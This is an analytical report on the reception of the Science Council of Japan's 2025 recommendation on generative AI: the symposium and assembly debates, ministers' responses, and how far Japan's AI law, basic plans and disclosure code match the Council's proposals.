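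The opinion on education data says that records of adult training could help people find jobs that suit their skills and help companies decide where to place employees. It recognises that employers have a direct financial interest in such data and that rules made for schools will not be enough. It also says small firms should benefit, though an appendix expresses doubt that many could run such a system.

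The same appendix, which contains members' thoughts, not formal proposals, accepts that companies might withhold some information from employees, such as data used for selection. But under the main text, learners should benefit first and have access to their own data at any time. An employee denied promotion because of a training record would have good reason to want to see it.

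## How government and scholars responded

The 2025 recommendation was presented at a public symposium in July 2025 and at the Council's general assembly that October. Several members complained there that specialists in science and engineering had written it largely on their own. The government has since adopted policies that resemble many of the proposals. Work on some of these policies began before the recommendation came out, and there is no evidence so far that the Council's advice led to the rest.

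### The July 2025 symposium

The symposium took place on 17 July in the Council's auditorium and online. NII organised it with a subcommittee of the Committee on Informatics that studies problems arising from information technology. The Council's programme lists talks by the drafters on most chapters of the recommendation, from threats and legal concerns to effects on science and industry. Two talks added new material, one by Kei Okada, a professor at the University of Tokyo, on embodied AI (AI that controls a body such as a robot's), and one by Taiki Sakurai of Salamander Pictures on AI in anime production.

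Kurohashi told the assembly in October that embodied AI and the use of AI in scientific research had made the strongest impression at the symposium. But the Committee had deliberately left robots out of the recommendation. According to Shimojo, participants also discussed "sandboxes", in which a society tries out a technology before settling the rules. The next day, he and scholars from Section I began to discuss how to govern AI and how it can reflect a variety of human opinions.

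The drafters gave most of the symposium's talks and NII co-hosted it, so the event served more to present the recommendation than to test it, and the assembly asked harder questions.

### The assembly debate

According to the Council's verbatim record of 27 October 2025, 148 members were present, including 29 online. Eleven members asked questions after Kurohashi's lecture, six of them from Section I, which covers the humanities and social sciences. Kurohashi and Shimojo gave most of the answers, with help from Seiichi Uchida of Kyushu University, another Committee member.

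Mitsuru Haga of Section I asked why the section's members had not taken an active part in preparing a text that calls for human-centred AI and dialogue between disciplines. Shimojo answered that the Committee had been in a hurry, had brought in some legal experts, and now wanted to work with the other sections. Haga replied that law was important, but thinking about AI also needed *The Tale of Genji*, the eleventh-century court novel. Noyuri Mima, also of Section I, found it very regrettable that Section III had done the work alone.

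Saigusa, the vice-president who had asked for an early text, said that other committees should now write about education, daily life, creativity and values. Speed was a fair reason to start with a small group, but the follow-up was limited. None of the three AI-related documents of 2026 was mainly about AI's effect on creativity or human values.

Mima also raised the effect of chatbots on the mental health of children and adults. She asked whether the Council could issue emergency advice without waiting for legislation, and whether it could name red lines that AI must not cross. Shimojo supported the idea and said he would like the president to pursue it. Judging by their titles, none of the documents on the Council's lists up to early September 2026 contains such advice.

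Tadashi Otsuka of Section I worried that people, especially small children, would come to depend on AI, and asked whether the recommendation dealt with this. Shimojo said the recommendation discusses both teaching with AI and teaching critical thinking without AI, and mentions Sweden's more restrictive approach in the early years.

Kazuto Kato of Osaka University, whom the new Council elected president a year later, wanted more attention to people's everyday lives. He gave the example of software that imitates a dead person or estimates what an unconscious patient near death would want. Kurohashi first treated this as a medical question. Kato objected that recreating the dead goes far beyond medicine, and Kurohashi suggested that the subcommittee behind the July symposium could discuss it. Kato concluded that the humanities and social sciences would have to work on such problems together.

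Naoko Matsumoto of Section I asked whether AI would push everyone towards the same answers. Kurohashi was not very worried, because the training data are varied and a model answers differently when a user asks it to take another point of view. Shimojo was more cautious, pointing out that varied answers depend on users asking varied questions, and that AI could reinforce the narrow circles of opinion already found on the internet. His answer is closer to the recommendation's warning about heavy use of one model.

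Takehiko Kobayashi of Section II said that his students write poor answers in class but hand in enormous reports when they can work at home. With 50 or 60 students, he would be tempted to have AI mark the reports, and then nobody would know what the exercise was for. He also feared that children who grow up with AI will think little of what they can create themselves. Uchida replied that models learn from existing human work and have trouble producing anything truly new, that people decide what is valuable, and that synthesizers did not put an end to orchestras. The synthesizer example does little to address Kobayashi's concern about how children will see their own work. Kobayashi thought that people would find out only through experience.

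Several members asked about books and languages. Taikan Oki, the head of Section III, feared that scholars would ignore material that is not online, including many older Japanese books and papers. Kurohashi agreed that these works need digitising and said models can interpret classical Japanese without paired modern translations. Teruyuki Hirota, an education scholar, asked whether publishers would die out. Shimojo expected publishers to change form and survive, as they had when the internet arrived, and said AI could lead readers to books.

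The linguist Toshiyuki Sadanobu, concerned about the many languages and dialects that are dying out, asked whether some nuances will always be impossible to translate. He argued that a language is also a source of thought and a sense of belonging. Kurohashi, who has worked on language processing, estimated that AI could handle about 99% of translation. He thought this would help small languages, since their speakers could communicate with others without giving up their own language. That may be true, but he did not discuss the risk that good translation could also give people less reason to learn a small language.

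Oki asked whether AI could come up with an original scientific question. Kurohashi said nobody knew yet. He thought AI was very good at applying ideas from one field to another, and hoped that coming up with the most surprising new ones would remain a human task. Takashi Oguchi of Section III asked for guidance on peer review, because journals struggle to find reviewers while publishers such as Elsevier forbid reviewers to use AI. Kurohashi said the Committee wanted to prepare at least a summary of the issues.

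Sachiko Isobe of Section II doubted that countries would agree on international rules while they were turning inward, and asked whether Japan needed its own models. Kurohashi expected like-minded countries to make progress through their AI safety institutes. He also warned of growing dependence on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, and argued that Japan needs its own models for education and economic security. He said he was speaking partly as head of NII, which builds such models.

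### What ministers said

Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for the Council, opened the October assembly. She called generative AI an important social issue and said she hoped for a useful debate, but she did not comment on the recommendation and left before the lecture. Four months earlier, on 11 June 2025, the Council's president, Mamoru Mitsuishi, had briefly met her predecessor, Manabu Sakai. The Diet passed the law on the Council's new form that same day. According to the Council's report of a press conference on 12 June, Mitsuishi and Sakai agreed on the need for good communication.

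Mitsuishi and vice-president Junko Hibiya handed the G7 academies' statements to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on 12 June 2026. According to the Council's secretariat, she called all the themes important, wanted government and scholars to work together more closely, and hoped the Council would help solve such problems. None of that year's statements was about AI, so she was not responding to the Council's advice on it.

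There is just as little evidence from the ministries. The education ministry's advisory body on scholarship discussed the future of research in the age of AI on 30 November 2026. Judging by their titles, none of the eight items in the ministry's *Papers for the 99th Meeting of the Subdivision on Science* (2026) is a Council document. The Cabinet Office also does not mention the Council in its July slides, *The Current State of AI Policy* (2026). Officials may still have cited the Council inside the education ministry's papers, in the Diet or in the cabinet's AI panels.

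At the October assembly, Norio Ozaki of Section II linked a justice ministry campaign against genetic discrimination to three earlier Council recommendations, but Kurohashi made no similar claim of influence for the recommendation on AI.

### The proposals and Japan's AI policy

The government had probably drafted most of Japan's AI law by the time the recommendation appeared, because the Diet passed the law only three months later, on 28 May 2025. The law created a headquarters in which the prime minister and all other ministers coordinate AI policy. It also requires a basic plan for AI, and the government adopted the first in December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026. Under the law, officials can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and can give companies guidance and advice.

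The table compares the main proposals with these and other measures. "Before" and "after" are relative to 27 February 2025. "Not adopted" means the Cabinet Office lists no such measure in its July 2026 outline of the law, the second plan and the official guideline on responsible AI.

| Group | Proposal | What Japan did | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | A national strategy | An AI strategy council was meeting by 2023; the law and the basic plans followed in 2025 and 2026 | Partly before, mostly after |
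| | More data and computing power | The second plan covers both, along with electricity supply | After |
| | Support for open Japanese models | NII was already building models; the second plan supports models suited to Japanese culture, but the outline does not require openness | Partly before |
| | Japanese views in global rules | Japan led the G7's Hiroshima AI Process from 2023 and now wants to host an AI summit | Before |
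| Operation | Evaluation of risks and preparation for failures | The AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024; the first plan called for about twice the staff | Before, expanded after |
| | Proof that nobody has tampered with a model | No measure listed | Not adopted |
| Institutions | Agile governance | Guidelines for businesses existed already; the government endorsed an agile approach in its December 2025 guideline and second plan | Partly before |
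| | Disclosure by companies | A voluntary code on training data took effect in practice in October 2026 | Partly, after |
| | Lighter sanctions for companies that help investigators; quick redress for victims | No measure listed | Not adopted |
| Education | Retraining and critical use of AI | The second plan covers AI literacy for everyone, retraining and critical thinking | After |

Government policy matches the Council's advice most closely where that advice was broad. Most governments with an AI policy would want more computing power and better education, so agreement on these points is weak evidence of the Council's influence. Agile governance is a more distinctive idea, and the government promises "responsible agile governance" in its second plan. But it may have taken the idea from its own earlier work or from the same legal scholars who advised the Council. Adopting the Council's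 suggestion on sanctions would be stronger evidence of influence, because few other bodies are likely to have proposed the same thing by chance, but the government has not done so.

The disclosure code only partly matches the recommendation. The government asks companies that develop or offer generative AI to publish information about their training data and the programs that collect it from the web. Kanehiro Akinai reports in *Generative AI Intellectual Property Code: Five Companies File on the First Day* (2026) that filing began on 26 October. Google and SB Intuitions, whose staff had helped to draft the recommendation, were among the first five. The code has no legal force and officials do not check the filings, though anyone can read them. Google and another company, ABEJA, said they would not answer rights holders who ask about a particular web address. An artist who reads their general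 policies therefore cannot use the code to find out from either company whether it trained on her website.

The government has put more weight than the Council on robots and industry-specific AI systems, which it sees as a way to use Japan's industrial experience and ease its labour shortage. The sectors with serious shortages still use little generative AI. In a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers, 46.8% of those in information and communications said their employer used or was testing generative AI, compared with 17.7% in construction, 12.4% in transport and 8.9% in medicine, care and welfare (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *Government's AI Strategy Panel Presents a Draft Picture of "AX" in 2030*, 2026). This fits the Committee's expectation that AI would help least with physical work.

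In October 2026 the government's expert panel on AI strategy set out plans for three working groups, and their subjects overlap with questions the Council had left open:

- Seven members, including the University of Tokyo law professor George Shishido, are to consider new rules, including changes to the AI law, for powerful AI that endangers people's lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour. Their first meeting was due on 28 October.
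- Six members, including the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, are to choose indicators for the basic plan by the end of March 2027. They will discuss whether to count public and private investment and how to measure changes in the way organisations work.
- Five members are to study work, education and effects on mind and body.

The first group's task is close to Mima's request for red lines, and the second group could supply measurable targets, which the recommendation lacks. The Cabinet Office also plans to survey companies and workers about AI's effect on jobs and wages, which the Committee did not estimate. The government intends to publish interim conclusions at the end of 2026 and a third basic plan in 2027, so whether to revise the law was still undecided in early December.

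### Press, evaluation and outreach

The recommendation seems to have received little press coverage. Three web searches and two news searches in Japanese found no newspaper report on it, but the news searches went back only a few weeks and could easily have missed articles from early 2025. Reporters attended the press conference on 27 February 2025, but the secretariat left their questions on AI out of the Council's report of the event. Mitsuishi also read out his statement on the Council's legal form at the conference, which may have drawn attention away from AI.

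The sharpest known criticism therefore came from the Council's own members. Mitsuishi told the October assembly that he had published a reply to the Council's external evaluators, but he did not say whether any of their points concerned AI.

The Council's international advisory board, with members from the British, French, German and American academies, met on 5 October 2025 and commented on how the Council prepares its advice. Vice-president Iso reported that the foreign academies review a text in one stage, while the Council uses two. Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, suggested simplifying this, and Iso said the Council would consider joint reviews in the next term. Judging by the recommendation on AI, a single stage could save considerable time. Board members also said that scientific advice should give governments a choice of options instead of a single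 right answer. Most of the twelve proposals on AI set out one course of action.

The Council and Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, also announced a free event on living with AI for students from junior high school to university, to be held on 8 August 2026. The Council's flyer lists six speakers from engineering, the life sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. It includes talks on how AI works and on its use in medicine and farming, followed by a discussion with the students. Kurohashi and Mima were both on the programme, so the students could expect a wider range of views than the Committee had brought together to write the recommendation.
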